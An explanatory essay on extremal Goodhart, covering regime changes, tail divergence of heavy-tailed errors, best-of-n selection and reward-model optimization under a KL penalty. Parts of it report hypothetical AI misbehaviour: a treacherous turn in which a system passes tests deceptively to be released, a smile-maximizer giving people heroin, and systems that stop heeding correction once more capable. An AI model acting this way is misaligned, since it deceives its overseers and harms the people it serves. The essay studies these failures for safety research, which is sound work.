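# Extremal Goodhart and regime changes at extreme values of an optimized measure

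## What extremal Goodhart is

Extremal Goodhart occurs when someone pushes a measure so far beyond its usual range that it stops tracking its goal. The measure tracks the goal well within that range, but other causes take over at the extremes. The AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant introduced the term in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) with an example from basketball. Height helps a player directly, and across ordinary people it goes together with ability, so a scout who knew only strangers' heights would do well to pick the tall ones. But a scout who picked the tallest person on record would get Robert Wadlow, who stood 2.72 m (8 ft 11 in) and would have struggled to play at all. A pituitary disorder had made him grow to that height, and he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet.

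Basketball ability is the goal, G, which the scout wants but cannot score directly. Height is the measure, M, which many writers call the proxy. The scout can score height and therefore selects on it. When both are on the same scale, M = G + error. Optimization pressure is how hard the scout selects. Choosing the tallest of ten strangers applies a little pressure, and the person chosen will still be of a height at which the rule has held before. Choosing the tallest person who ever lived applies about as much pressure as is possible with humans.

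Wadlow is one man among billions, so he hardly changes the correlation between height and ability. More generally, Garrabrant notes that few naturally occurring cases have an extreme M, so all of them can have a low G while the correlation stays strong. Whether the scout could have discovered the problem by testing players of ordinary height is a separate dispute. Garrabrant also suggests that patterns "tend to break at simple joints", and "M is very large" is a simple way to mark off a set of cases. This is more a rule of thumb than an argument, but the human taste for sugar fits it. When sugar was scarce, sweetness was correlated with nutrition and survival. People later sought out sugar in amounts their ancestors never encountered, and became less healthy.

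### Goodhart's law and the four mechanisms

The other half of the name comes from Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England who spoke at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, credits one of the papers with the first reference to "Goodhart's Law". That paper, which Goodhart reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), dealt with Britain's troubled experience with a system of monetary control introduced in 1971. Goodhart stated the law in a single sentence, writing that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. He later described it, in *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018), as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis.

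The regularity was the demand for money, meaning how much money households and firms would hold, which economists at the Bank had equations to predict from real income, prices and interest rates. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), fitted such equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and compared their predictions with the next ten quarters. Broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew faster than predicted in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of them the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. For narrow money, only two errors were that large. Hacche thought faulty equations might explain part of the failure, but that a change in structure was the more likely cause. By September 1971, a reform had ended the ceilings on bank lending and the clearing banks' agreement on interest rates, and the banks had begun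 to compete for large deposits.

Garrabrant's claim was that Goodhart's one sentence covers at least four mechanisms, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, then worked out more formally. Basketball supplies an example of each:

- Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Whoever selects for a high M also selects for a high error, so a random seven-footer will probably be a worse player than the height alone suggests.
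- Extremal Goodhart arises because options with an extreme M differ in kind from those on which anyone checked the relation. Wadlow is the example.
- Causal Goodhart arises when someone intervenes on the measure and the goal does not move with it. Garrabrant imagines a person who wants to be taller, notices that tall people are good at basketball, and starts practising. (Height is the goal in this case and skill the measure.)
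- Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with aims of their own, who learn what the measure is and game it. Aspiring professionals might lie about their height.

Hacche's explanation does not depend on the money stock reaching an extreme value. Garrabrant regards adversarial Goodhart as the main mechanism behind the original law. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, takes Goodhart to have noticed that inference breaks down after the rules change. Goodhart's later work also concerns people who react. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, model the bias that appears when people manipulate the inputs to a prediction. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the original law does not seem to be about regressional Goodhart. One could object to extremal Goodhart on the same ground, since selection alone is enough to produce it, without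 an opponent or new rules. The name is best taken as an extension of Goodhart's remark.

### Model insufficiency and regime change

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two forms. In the form they call model insufficiency, the same relation between measure and goal holds at all values, but the measure's designer modeled it too simply from a limited range of observations. In their machine learning example, someone takes the relation to be a low-degree polynomial because its higher-order terms are small in the observed region.

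Suppose, for example, that the true relation is G = M − M³/10,000, and all the data have M between 0 and 10. The cubic term never exceeds 0.1 in that range, so almost anyone would settle for the straight line G = M. At M = 50 the neglected term is 12.5. G peaks at about 38.5 when M is near 58, and by M = 100 it has fallen back to zero, where the straight line gives 100. The same relation holds throughout, and more precise data could have revealed the cubic term even at M = 5. Manheim and Garrabrant therefore attribute this kind of error to simplification and see no fundamental obstacle to a better estimate.

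In a regime change, the process that links measure and goal is itself different beyond some point. Someone can learn the correct relation for the whole observed range and still be wrong outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant write it in two pieces:

G = M + x, where M ≤ a

G = M + y, where M > a

The value a is the break point, and x and y are unspecified. Suppose both are constants, with x = 2, y = −30 and a = 80. An option that scores 80 is worth 82, but an option that scores 81 is worth 51. In terms of M = G + error, the error jumps from −2 to +30. For a buyer who has only seen scores up to 80, the formula G = M + 2 fits every option perfectly, but it overstates the worth of any option that scores above 80 by 32.

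Past the break, G still rises one for one with M, but an option has to score above 112 to beat the one that scored 80. If no option scores that high, the buyer should choose the one that scored 80. This is milder than Wadlow's case, in which further height would presumably have made matters worse. The formula also allows breaks that help. With y = +30, G would jump up at the break, so any reason to expect breaks to do harm has to come from outside the formula.

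The two forms differ in whether the same causes operate on both sides of the break point. That is a fact about the world, and we cannot determine it from the formula alone. A formula in two pieces is still one function, and a flexible enough model with data from both sides would learn it.

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate regime change with two wind examples that are less alike than they look. In the first, M is measured wind speed and G is wind damage, and the instrument reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. At the top of the instrument's range, a given reading therefore goes with more damage than the earlier data would suggest. The wind itself behaves as before, and a sturdier instrument would remove the error in the reading.

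In the second, M is height above the ground and G is wind speed. Inside the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, friction with the ground slows the air, and wind speed has a regular relation to height. Above the layer, that friction no longer governs the wind, and the relation changes. Someone with perfect measurements from inside the layer could still extrapolate wrongly to the wind above it. To avoid the error, they would have to know something about the upper air.

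Garrabrant's own mathematical example predates this division and fits it awkwardly. Let M and G, both measured in standard deviations, have a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, and suppose that only points within a distance of 5 from the centre are possible. Among several hundred random draws, the highest M will be near 3. The correlation predicts a G of 2.4 for that draw, and the limit hardly matters because it allows G to be as high as 4. With enough further draws, M reaches 4.9. The correlation now predicts a G of 3.9, but the limit allows no more than about 1, and the largest possible G falls to zero as M approaches 5. Harder search therefore improves both quantities at first, but eventually the limit forces G down. The example fits the division awkwardly because it involves neither an oversimplified curve nor a second process that starts at some value of M. The drop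 in G comes from a boundary that is independent of the correlation, and a searcher who never went past M = 3 would have had little reason to notice it.

### How regime change differs from causal Goodhart

People who optimize a measure usually act on the world to raise it, as well as choosing among existing options, so a regime change is easy to confuse with causal Goodhart. The two can also have the same symptoms. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that extreme interventions can be less effective than moderate ones under causal Goodhart too.

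Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart is whether the problem goes away when one samples a case with a high M instead of causing the high M. If a coach puts the players in thick-soled shoes, their measured height rises but their ability does not. This is causal Goodhart, and it goes away as soon as the coach returns to choosing among people as they are. The problem with choosing Wadlow remains. Nobody made him tall in order to win at basketball, and a scout who only looked for the tallest man alive would still have chosen badly.

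The same test distinguishes the wind examples. Manheim and Garrabrant's example of causal Goodhart is a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Building many windmills in one area changes the wind there enough to invalidate the relation the regulator relied on. An observer who only picked out windy places and built nothing would avoid this problem but would still have trouble with the boundary layer, because the relation between height and wind changes there whether or not anyone builds.

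The test distinguishes causal Goodhart from the other three mechanisms, but not those three from each other. A failure that still occurs under selection alone could be due to a regime change, ordinary noise, or manipulation.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) do not fully separate extremal from causal Goodhart. They consider a regulator who only selects and has overlooked a cause X, so that the measure M is the goal G plus X plus noise. If X varies as the regulator already expected the error to vary, it adds noise and makes regressional Goodhart worse. If X has some other distribution, the result is model insufficiency. And if X "contains some nonlinearity, it is a regime change". A mistake about causes can therefore produce extremal Goodhart without any intervention. They add that a regime change can in turn be the source of a mistake about causes, and that the same mistake leads to causal Goodhart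 when the regulator intervenes and to extremal or regressional Goodhart when the regulator selects.

They say little about what nonlinearity in X means, but Wadlow's case suggests one reading. His disorder was an overlooked cause of height. Nearly everyone lacks it, so it barely affects the ordinary correlation, yet it accounts for much of the height of the very tallest people. If we treat the disorder only as a rare, lopsided addition to height, it looks like model insufficiency. But it also left him unable to walk without braces, which changed how much his height could help him as a player, and in that respect it is a regime change.

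*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (Manheim, 2018) classifies a failure as causal Goodhart only if the regulator's action changes the causal structure. For example, someone might get rid of birds because they eat crops, when the birds had also been eating other pests. False beliefs about causes, without such a change, lead only to regressional or extremal Goodhart.

Mateusz's later *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* uses causal diagrams, in which arrows show which variables affect which. It classes causal Goodhart as an error about structure, such as a missing or mistaken arrow, and extremal Goodhart as an error about function, where the optimizer has the right arrows but the wrong formula for how one variable responds to another. The boundary layer fits this scheme well, since height does affect wind speed and only the formula fails. Wadlow's disorder,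 the overlooked cause in the standard example of extremal Goodhart, fits less well, because the scheme counts failing to identify a relevant variable as an error about structure and so would group it with causal Goodhart.

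## The view that moderate optimization cannot reveal the break

Several of the researchers who first described extremal Goodhart think that ordinary testing gives little protection against it. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of unsolved problems about AI systems that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call the failure "especially scary" and write that an optimizer can behave very differently in different contexts, often "with little or no warning". While optimization is weak, an observer may see no sign that the measure is breaking down.

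They relate the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Interpolation means estimating a value that lies among values already measured. A scout who has watched several hundred players between 1.70 m and 2.10 m tall can estimate how good a new player of 2 m will be, and knows from experience how far off such estimates usually are. Extrapolation means applying the same formula beyond the measured range, such as to Wadlow's 2.72 m. The formula still gives an answer there, but the scout has no experience of how wrong it might be.

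Demski and Garrabrant also roughly order the four mechanisms by how much optimization power each needs to appear. Regressional Goodhart comes first, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial. A team that has corrected for noise may therefore believe it has dealt with Goodhart's law when it has not optimized hard enough for the next mechanism to appear.

### Why clean tests leave the odds unchanged

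Suppose someone tests many options, all with M below some value a, and finds that G = M every time. The argument that these tests cannot reveal a break at a has four steps.

1. One hypothesis is that G = M everywhere. A rival hypothesis is that G = M up to a, and that G is much lower beyond it.
2. Both hypotheses predict exactly the results the tester saw.
3. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after some data come in are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other, and here it equals 1.
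4. The odds therefore stay where they were, and a million more tests of the same kind would not move them.

No number of measurements below a can reveal a regime change at a. This is also true of noisy measurements, as long as both hypotheses predict the same noise. Under model insufficiency, by contrast, more data can help. If each measurement of G has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, about 900 measurements at M = 10 would be enough to tell the earlier curve, G = M − M³/10,000, from the line G = M, because the difference of 0.1 would be three standard errors.

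Real cases can be hard to classify. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use Newtonian mechanics as an example in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Newton's theory had a long record of success, but it would fail if used to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. The only advance hints were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit that the theory did not predict. However, the example is closer to model insufficiency than to a regime change, because relativistic corrections apply at every speed. They are tiny at low speeds but not zero, which is why astronomers could detect an anomaly.

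Clean tests count against breaks within the tested range. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of no break, and a 10% chance each of a single break at M = 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Clean results up to 3.5 rule out the first three breaks, which raises the chance of no break to 71%. But the odds between no break and a break at 4 are still five to one, and the chance of a break in the untested range has also risen, from 20% to 29%.

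### Rare options and absent options

More testing helps if the options beyond the break are rare in the tests. It does not help if they are absent.

Suppose options beyond the break are rare. Let M follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let G = M when M is at most 4, and G = M − 10 when M is above 4. A random option has M above 4 about 3 times in 100,000, so someone who draws 1,000 options and checks G for each will miss the break about 97% of the time. Even across the whole population, the correlation between M and G is 0.998.

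Best-of-n sampling draws n options at random and keeps the one with the highest M. That option's expected G is its expected M minus 10 times the probability that its M exceeds 4.

| Options drawn (n) | Expected highest M | Chance that it passes 4 | Expected G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.3% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 27% | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 96% | −5.2 |

A team that moved from 100 draws to 1,000 would usually see its results improve and would have good reason to continue, even though expected G peaks at a little under 1,000 draws. The failure would also look different to the team than the averages suggest. At 10,000 draws, expected G is about 1.1, but hardly any search returns an option worth that amount. Roughly 73% of searches return one worth about 3.7, better than anything the team is used to, and the rest return one worth about −5.8.

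Manheim and Garrabrant use a slightly different form of selection, in which a regulator sets a cutoff and accepts every option whose M is at least that high. With the same numbers, the accepted options have an average G of 2.4 at a cutoff of 2, 3.0 at a cutoff of 3, and −5.8 at a cutoff of 4. At a cutoff of 3, only about 2% of the accepted options lie beyond the break, so a regulator who checked a few dozen of them could easily find nothing wrong.

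Yet a tester who drew 100,000 options would find this break 96% of the time. The tester would only need to check the option with the highest M, because if any option has passed 4, that one has. So whether testing misses the break depends on how many options the tester draws compared with whoever searches later. If the tester draws 1,000 options and someone later searches 100,000, there is a 93% chance that the tests miss the break and the later search lands beyond it. With those numbers swapped, the chance is about 0.1%.

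A similar comparison holds wherever the break lies. Let p be the share of options beyond it, N the number drawn in testing and n the number drawn in one later search. The chance that the tests miss the break and the later search lands beyond it is

(1 − p)^N × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

When N is ten times n, this is never more than about 3.5%, whatever p is. When N is a hundredth of n, it can be as high as 95%. (Someone who runs the later search many times draws more options in total, and the tests would have to grow to match.)

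So the argument is strongest when the tester cannot search as hard as the eventual user. If one bad choice is tolerable, a team can increase n gradually until the first failure. In the worked example, it would have an even chance of hitting the break within its first 22,000 draws, and would lose about 6 when it did. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with AI systems that could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the first failure. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* argues that experience with AI so far does not support this picture of a single threshold beyond which everything is lost. It also criticizes the book for dwelling on nuclear reactor and spacecraft accidents while leaving out the reactors and spacecraft that worked. If the early failures of AI systems are mild and visible, increasing optimization gradually would reveal many breaks with tolerable losses.

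If some options become available only after testing, the chance of missing them in the tests is 100% for any sample size N. Options can be absent from the tests because the system cannot yet carry them out or because trying them would be too dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town before making him the real dictator of a country. A mock dictator cannot order the army to intimidate parliament, and the townspeople can still beat him up. Part of the worry is that Bob would behave well only while they were watching. But even if he were sincere, a longer trial in a town without an army would not show how he would use one.

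They also consider deceiving a weaker AI system into believing that it could take over, and training it not to. They object that a system weak enough to be fooled this way differs from one that sees a real opportunity, so the test would still leave out the options that matter.

### When the edge of the possible decides

*The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, an earlier version of Garrabrant's taxonomy, gives a simple example of a rare option. M is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, all equally likely, and G is the remainder when M is divided by 1,000. The two are equal except at M = 1,000, where G is 0. Their correlation is 0.994, and someone who draws 100 options at random will miss the exception about 90% of the time. But someone who picks the highest M from all 1,001 options will always choose the exception, and no option has a lower G.

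The same post contains Garrabrant's example of two correlated normal quantities confined to a disc. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, credits Garrabrant with observing that when two normally distributed quantities are positively correlated, taking the highest M is the best way to get a high G and will probably produce a very high one. Any decline in the disc example must therefore come from the disc's edge.

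With the earlier figures, a correlation of 0.8 and a limit of 5, the correlation predicts a G of 0.8M, and the disc allows a G of at most √(25 − M²). These two values are equal at about M = 3.9. Beyond that point, the edge of the disc increasingly determines the G that the searcher gets. With enough draws, G would still end up near 0 if the correlation were 0.5 or 0.99, because the final choice depends only on which points are possible.

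If there were no limit, only about one draw in 5,000 would fall outside the disc, so a tester with a few hundred draws would learn almost nothing from seeing none there. But the failure is gradual. The expected G of the chosen point is about 2.0 after 100 draws, 2.5 after 1,000 and 2.7 after 10,000, then falls to 2.6 after 100,000 and 2.4 after a million. The searcher would need tens of trillions of draws for M to reach 4.9, where G can be no higher than 1. The example supports the claim that moderate search can miss what will eventually matter, but someone who kept checking G while increasing the search would have plenty of time to stop.

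### A widening policy space

Yudkowsky's own version of the argument concerns AI systems whose options expand as they become more capable. Arbital's *Context disaster* compares testing to drawing balls from a barrel. Random draws from barrel A can support statistical guarantees about further draws from that barrel but not about draws from barrel B, although they may still be informative about B if the two barrels are alike. In a context disaster, people see a system behave well while it is weak, but the good outcomes do not continue once it is stronger.

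Arbital accepts that anyone who doubts a test needs substantive reasons to think the barrels differ, not just a general scepticism about induction. Nobody can prove that electrons have the same mass after 1 January 2017 as before, but it is reasonable to be confident that they do. The main reason Arbital gives for doubting a test is that a more capable system chooses from a wider set of policies.

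Suppose programmers build an AI system to produce as many smiles as possible. While it is weak, it can make people smile only by doing its work well. Later it might be able to produce more smiles than good work does, by giving people heroin or by covering whole galaxies with molecule-sized smiley faces. The system's goal has not changed, and it need not have hidden anything from the programmers.

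Arbital states this semi-formally. In the notation used here, M is the system's own utility function, meaning the quantity it tries to maximize, and G is what people truly value. An outcome in which nobody runs the system at all counts as G = 0. At time t the system can devise policies from a narrow set, Π₁, and at a later time u from a wider set, Π₂. Let π₁ be the policy in Π₁ with the highest expected M that the system can find at time t, and π₂ the corresponding policy in Π₂ at time u. E[G | π] is the expected G if the system follows policy π. The problem of "more options, more problems" occurs when all three of these hold:

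E[G | π₁] > 0, by the programmers' estimate at time t

E[G | π₁] > 0, by the system's estimate at time t

E[G | π₂] < 0, by the system's estimate at time u

Choosing the highest-scoring policy from the early options gives one that looks good for people, both to the programmers and to the system. Applying the same rule to the later options gives one that is bad for people, and the system can predict that it is.

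Watching M would not help. If Π₂ includes everything in Π₁, the best M in Π₂ is at least as high as the best in Π₁. If a system finds the best policy each time, M therefore stays the same or rises through the change, while G goes from positive to negative.

Repairs made during testing can also make the results misleading. In one of Arbital's stories, the system discovers that it can produce smiles by tickling people, and the programmers stop it. The same tendency returns later, when the system learns about heroin. A team that keeps patching a system until it passes will end up with clean tests whether or not it has removed the tendency behind the failures. The likelihood ratio of a clean result will therefore be close to 1, even for some problems that the tests originally exposed.

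A system's uncertainty may also keep it away from the break for a time. In an example from Arbital, programmers define human values for a system by some property of human brains, and they get the definition wrong. While the system knows little about brains, it treats human behaviour as evidence about its target, so it pays attention when someone shouts at it to stop. Later it scans a brain and works out that the definition favours giving people heroin, and it no longer needs the information in the shouting. People who tested the system during the early period would have found it cautious, because its uncertainty made it responsive to correction even though the definition was already wrong.

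More computing power can have a similar effect without adding any new physical options. Arbital uses the term "revving into the red" for cases where more computation takes some part of the system down an unusual path. For example, a system might at first consider only ordinary explanations of what it observes. With more computation, it might start to consider exotic ones in which its actions affect an unimaginably large universe, and tiny probabilities of huge effects would then dominate its decisions.

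### The safety test objection

The obvious answer is to test the system in a safe, realistic environment. Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, attributes this answer to critics of AI doomsday arguments. Developers would keep an advanced AI system in a sealed environment, simulate real situations for it, and release it only after it had behaved benevolently in many trials. The critics reason by induction that if the system repeatedly seems benevolent under realistic conditions, people are justified in believing that it is.

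The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued against that induction by describing what he called the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well because it knows it is being tested and wants its developers to release it. Danaher compares this to the way some theists respond to the problem of evil. They argue that suffering which seems pointless may serve some purpose beyond human understanding, so nobody can infer that it is pointless from how it seems. Danaher sees a serious drawback in such reasoning, which appears to imply that "no amount of empirical evidence could ever rule out" a treacherous turn.

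Yudkowsky accepts the implication if the only evidence is the short-term results of a system's outward behaviour. Suppose a stranger is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you. On Tuesday you repeatedly ask the stranger for five-dollar bills, and get them. An altruist and a con man would both hand them over, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. According to Arbital, though, this doesn't rule out every kind of evidence. People could try to monitor a system's thinking and keep a permanent record of it, starting before the system can form and hide an intention to deceive them.

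The likelihood ratio is close to 1 in this case because the con man knows what you are looking for. A regime change is a different failure, in which tests find no problem even though nobody is trying to pass them. In Arbital's formal statement, the two differ only in the sign of the system's own estimate of E[G | π₁] at time t, which is negative in a treacherous turn. The system already expects its present policy to turn out badly for people, while the programmers still expect it to turn out well.

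The difference matters for the safety test objection because a deceptive system that recognizes a test can pass it however realistic the test is in other respects, while a system that merely maximizes smiles has no reason to hold back. If simulated heroin were available in its sealed environment, the system would use it, and the developers would see the problem. The objection is therefore sound against failures without deception to the extent that developers can include in the test the options the system will have later. Yudkowsky's best reply is that they cannot include options that neither they nor the weaker system has thought of.

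### What the argument assumes

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the prior odds unchanged, but it does not determine what those odds should be. The argument that tests cannot reveal a break therefore applies in full only to someone who has no relevant knowledge beyond the test results.

Such a person would have no more reason to expect a harmful break than a helpful one. For any case in which G falls below M, *The reverse Goodhart problem* defines a mirror-image goal, G′ = 2M − G. In the worked example, G′ equals M up to 4 and M + 10 above it, so best-of-100,000 would have an expected value of about 14. Tests below 4 fit both goals perfectly. The post concludes that people who expect harm must know something specific about the goal they have in mind.

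A commenter on that post gives a more general reason for concern. Two quantities are usually unrelated unless something connects them, and a correlation in the tested range is not by itself a reason to expect one far outside it. On this view, G should by default fall back to its average. If G averaged 0 above the break in the worked example, best-of-100,000 would give about 0.2. The search would have been wasted, but the result would be far better than the −5.2 that follows from a drop of 10. One would need to know more about what lies beyond the break to expect real damage.

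In *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, Yudkowsky describes a Ponzi scheme whose spokesman points out that every past investor who withdrew money after two years received 144% of the original stake. One would expect the same payments from a brilliant investor and from a fraudster who pays early investors with the money of later ones. Yudkowsky argues that when two theories explain a narrow set of observations equally well, people have to choose between them by what else they know about the world, including how common such frauds are.

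Demski and Garrabrant are less confident that outside knowledge will be enough. They say a Bayesian could in principle deal with extremal Goodhart by using a prior that properly accounts for the possible risks. But a strong optimizer selects proposals because they look good according to that prior, so it tends to find the places where the prior is wrong. They do not think human judgement could be trusted here either. This is a reason to doubt any particular prior, and a stronger one the harder the optimizer searches, but it does not make all priors equally bad. Someone who has measured the wind only near the ground but knows about the boundary layer has good reason to expect a different relation higher up.

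## The view that tail statistics explain the divergence

A measure can also fail at the extremes without a regime change. On this view, one process generates every option, and the relation between the measure M and the goal G has no break point. The outcome depends on how common very large errors are compared with very large values of G. If large errors are common enough, they account for most of the highest scores, and M and G diverge among the top options (tail divergence).

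In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), the AI safety researchers Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa worked out the idea for an error independent of the goal. The view's main strength is that it yields theorems whose conditions people can try to measure. But it is narrower than the worry about unseen regimes, and Thomas and Kwa state that they model only regressional Goodhart.

### Normal goal and normal error

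Suppose G is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal and independent of G, with mean 0 and variance ε², so ε² is the ratio of the error's variance to G's. Someone sees that an option has M = m and wants to know what G to expect.

Since M = G + error and the two parts are independent, their variances add, and M has a variance of 1 + ε². The covariance of G and M is 1, because the error contributes nothing to it. Now let b = 1/(1 + ε²) and consider the remainder G − bM. Its covariance with M is 1 − b(1 + ε²), which is 0. For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance means independence, so the remainder averages 0 whatever M is. It follows that

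E[G | M = m] = m / (1 + ε²)

This is an upward-sloping straight line, so harder selection always raises the expected G. With ε = 1, half of any score is luck on average. The best of 1,000 options has an expected M of about 4.6 and an expected G of 2.3. For the best of a million, the expected values are 6.9 and 3.4. The gap between M and G grows from 2.3 to 3.4, but G improves too. Thomas and Kwa describe such a measure as "inefficient, but it's not doomed".

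Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, imagines a government programme that tests 2,000 health interventions. If the noise in the trials has the same standard deviation as the interventions' true quality, an intervention that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. If the noise has three times the standard deviation of quality, a score of 10 implies an expected quality of only 1.

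When nobody knows how noisy each trial was, expected quality can fall as the score rises. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in half the trials and 3 in the other half, expected quality rises to about 0.64 at a score of 2.5, falls to about 0.52 at a score of 4.5, and then climbs again. A precise trial is so unlikely to produce a score of 4.5 that such a score is mostly evidence of a noisy trial. Neyman then draws each trial's noise level from a log-normal distribution, which occasionally gives enormous values. Expected quality now peaks at 0.57, at a score of about 2.8, and declines from there without recovering, even though no intervention behaves differently at high scores.

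### Why one huge error becomes the likeliest explanation

Neyman's log-normal noise is a heavy-tailed error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x, written F̄(x), shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x increases, meaning that e^(tx) × F̄(x) grows without limit for every t > 0. Power laws are also heavy-tailed, but normal distributions are not.

Tail statistics affect how two independent quantities are likely to reach a large total. Suppose G and the error both follow a standard normal distribution and add up to 12. The combination 6 + 6 is about 4 × 10¹⁵ times as likely as 12 + 0. The density of a normal distribution falls so quickly at extreme values that an even split is the most likely way to reach a high total, so G tends to be high when the total is.

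Thomas and Kwa compare this with densities proportional to e^(−√|x|), which are heavy-tailed. With these densities, 12 + 0 is about four times as likely as 6 + 6, and for a total of 100, a single value of 100 is about 60 times as likely as two of 50. A high score therefore almost always comes from one extreme component. If G and the error have equally heavy tails, each is equally likely to be the extreme one. If the error's tail is somewhat heavier, then at high enough scores the extreme component is nearly always the error.

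For example, suppose G is 0 or 10 with equal chances, so a random option averages 5. The error is either normal with a standard deviation of 5, exponential with a mean of 5, or drawn from a power law in which the chance of an error above x is 1/(1 + x)³. For each kind of error, the table gives the average G among options that score at least a given amount.

| Lowest M accepted | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
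|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 5.1 |

A bad option needs an error of 1,000 to score 1,000, and a good one needs an error of 990. Under the power law, these errors are almost equally rare, so the score no longer distinguishes good options from bad ones. Under the normal distribution, the larger error is far rarer, and under the exponential, it is rarer by the same factor at every threshold.

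Ordinary correlations would not reveal the divergence in advance. The measure with the power-law error has a correlation of 0.985 with the goal, and the other two have only 0.71. Half of the power-law errors are below 0.3. Only about one option in 2,300 scores 20 or more on that measure, and one in 90,000 scores 50 or more. A tester with a few hundred options would probably conclude that it was the best of the three.

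Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the general version of this pattern for goals with a highest possible value and an independent error. As best-of-n searches more options, the expected value of the goal approaches its maximum if the errors are normal, reaches a plateau if they are Laplace (exponential in both directions), and returns to the average of a random option if they are heavy-tailed. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) applies similar reasoning to problems with right and wrong answers, where the outcome depends on how the upper tail of correct answers' scores compares with that of wrong ones.

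In Gui and colleagues' simulations, a higher correlation delayed and softened the downturn but did not change which kinds of error produced one. Some heavy-tailed errors also take very many draws to have this effect. With one of their error distributions, G was still improving after 512 draws, although the theorem guarantees that it will eventually return to the average.

### The theorems on selecting above a threshold

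The goal need not have a highest value for selection to fail. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), the technical companion to Thomas and Kwa's post, contains the proofs, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, include them in a longer treatment. Both model optimization as accepting a random option from among those with M ≥ t, and then letting t increase without limit. The failure theorem assumes that G and the error are independent and that three conditions hold:

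- G has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. For large x, the sum of two independent errors must be about twice as likely to exceed x as a single error is.
- G's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor. That is, for some p > 1, t^p × P(G > t) / P(error > t) goes to zero.

The expected G of an accepted option then tends to E[G], the same as for an option picked at random. This is called catastrophic Goodhart, though the term means only that selection fails to improve G, not that it leads to disaster.

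The proof divides the possible values of G into four ranges, using a boundary h that grows slowly with t. If G is below −h, the error has to exceed t + h, and both are unlikely. If G is between h and t − h, then G and the error both have to be fairly large, which is a rare way to reach a high total when the error is heavy-tailed. If G is above t − h, M can reach t with only a small error, but G's lighter tail makes such values too rare to matter. In the remaining range, from −h to h, the error's tail is nearly flat because the range is so short. The condition M ≥ t therefore barely changes the relative probabilities of different values of G, and G keeps its ordinary distribution.

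A matching theorem covers light-tailed error. If P(error > t + 1) / P(error > t) goes to zero as t grows, as it does for a normal error, and if G is independent of the error and has a finite mean but no upper limit, then the expected G of an accepted option grows without limit as the acceptance threshold rises, whatever the shape of G's tail. If both tails are heavy but G's is sufficiently heavier, the average error of accepted options returns to the average for all options, and G accounts for the whole score.

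Independence also guarantees that selection is never worse, on average, than choosing at random. If the error is fixed at any value x, an option passes when G ≥ t − x, and discarding the low values of G can only raise its average. This is true for every x, so it is true overall. The theorems therefore cannot produce a case like Wadlow's, who would have been worse at basketball than a randomly chosen person.

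### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback to train language models to give responses with a high score, M, from a reward model. They usually subtract from M a penalty for the language model's KL divergence from the base model, which is the model before this training. The penalty is meant to keep the language model from drifting into responses the reward model wasn't trained to score. The KL divergence is the sum of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all responses x, where P(x) is the new model's probability of giving x and Q(x) is the base model's.

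Kwa and colleagues prove that if M is heavy-tailed under the base model, then for any target, some other model has an average M above the target and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. The proof modifies the base model so that responses with M above a threshold t occur a fraction c/t of the time. This raises the average M by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is about (c/t) × log(1/F̄(t)), where F̄(t) is the probability that a response from the base model has M above t.

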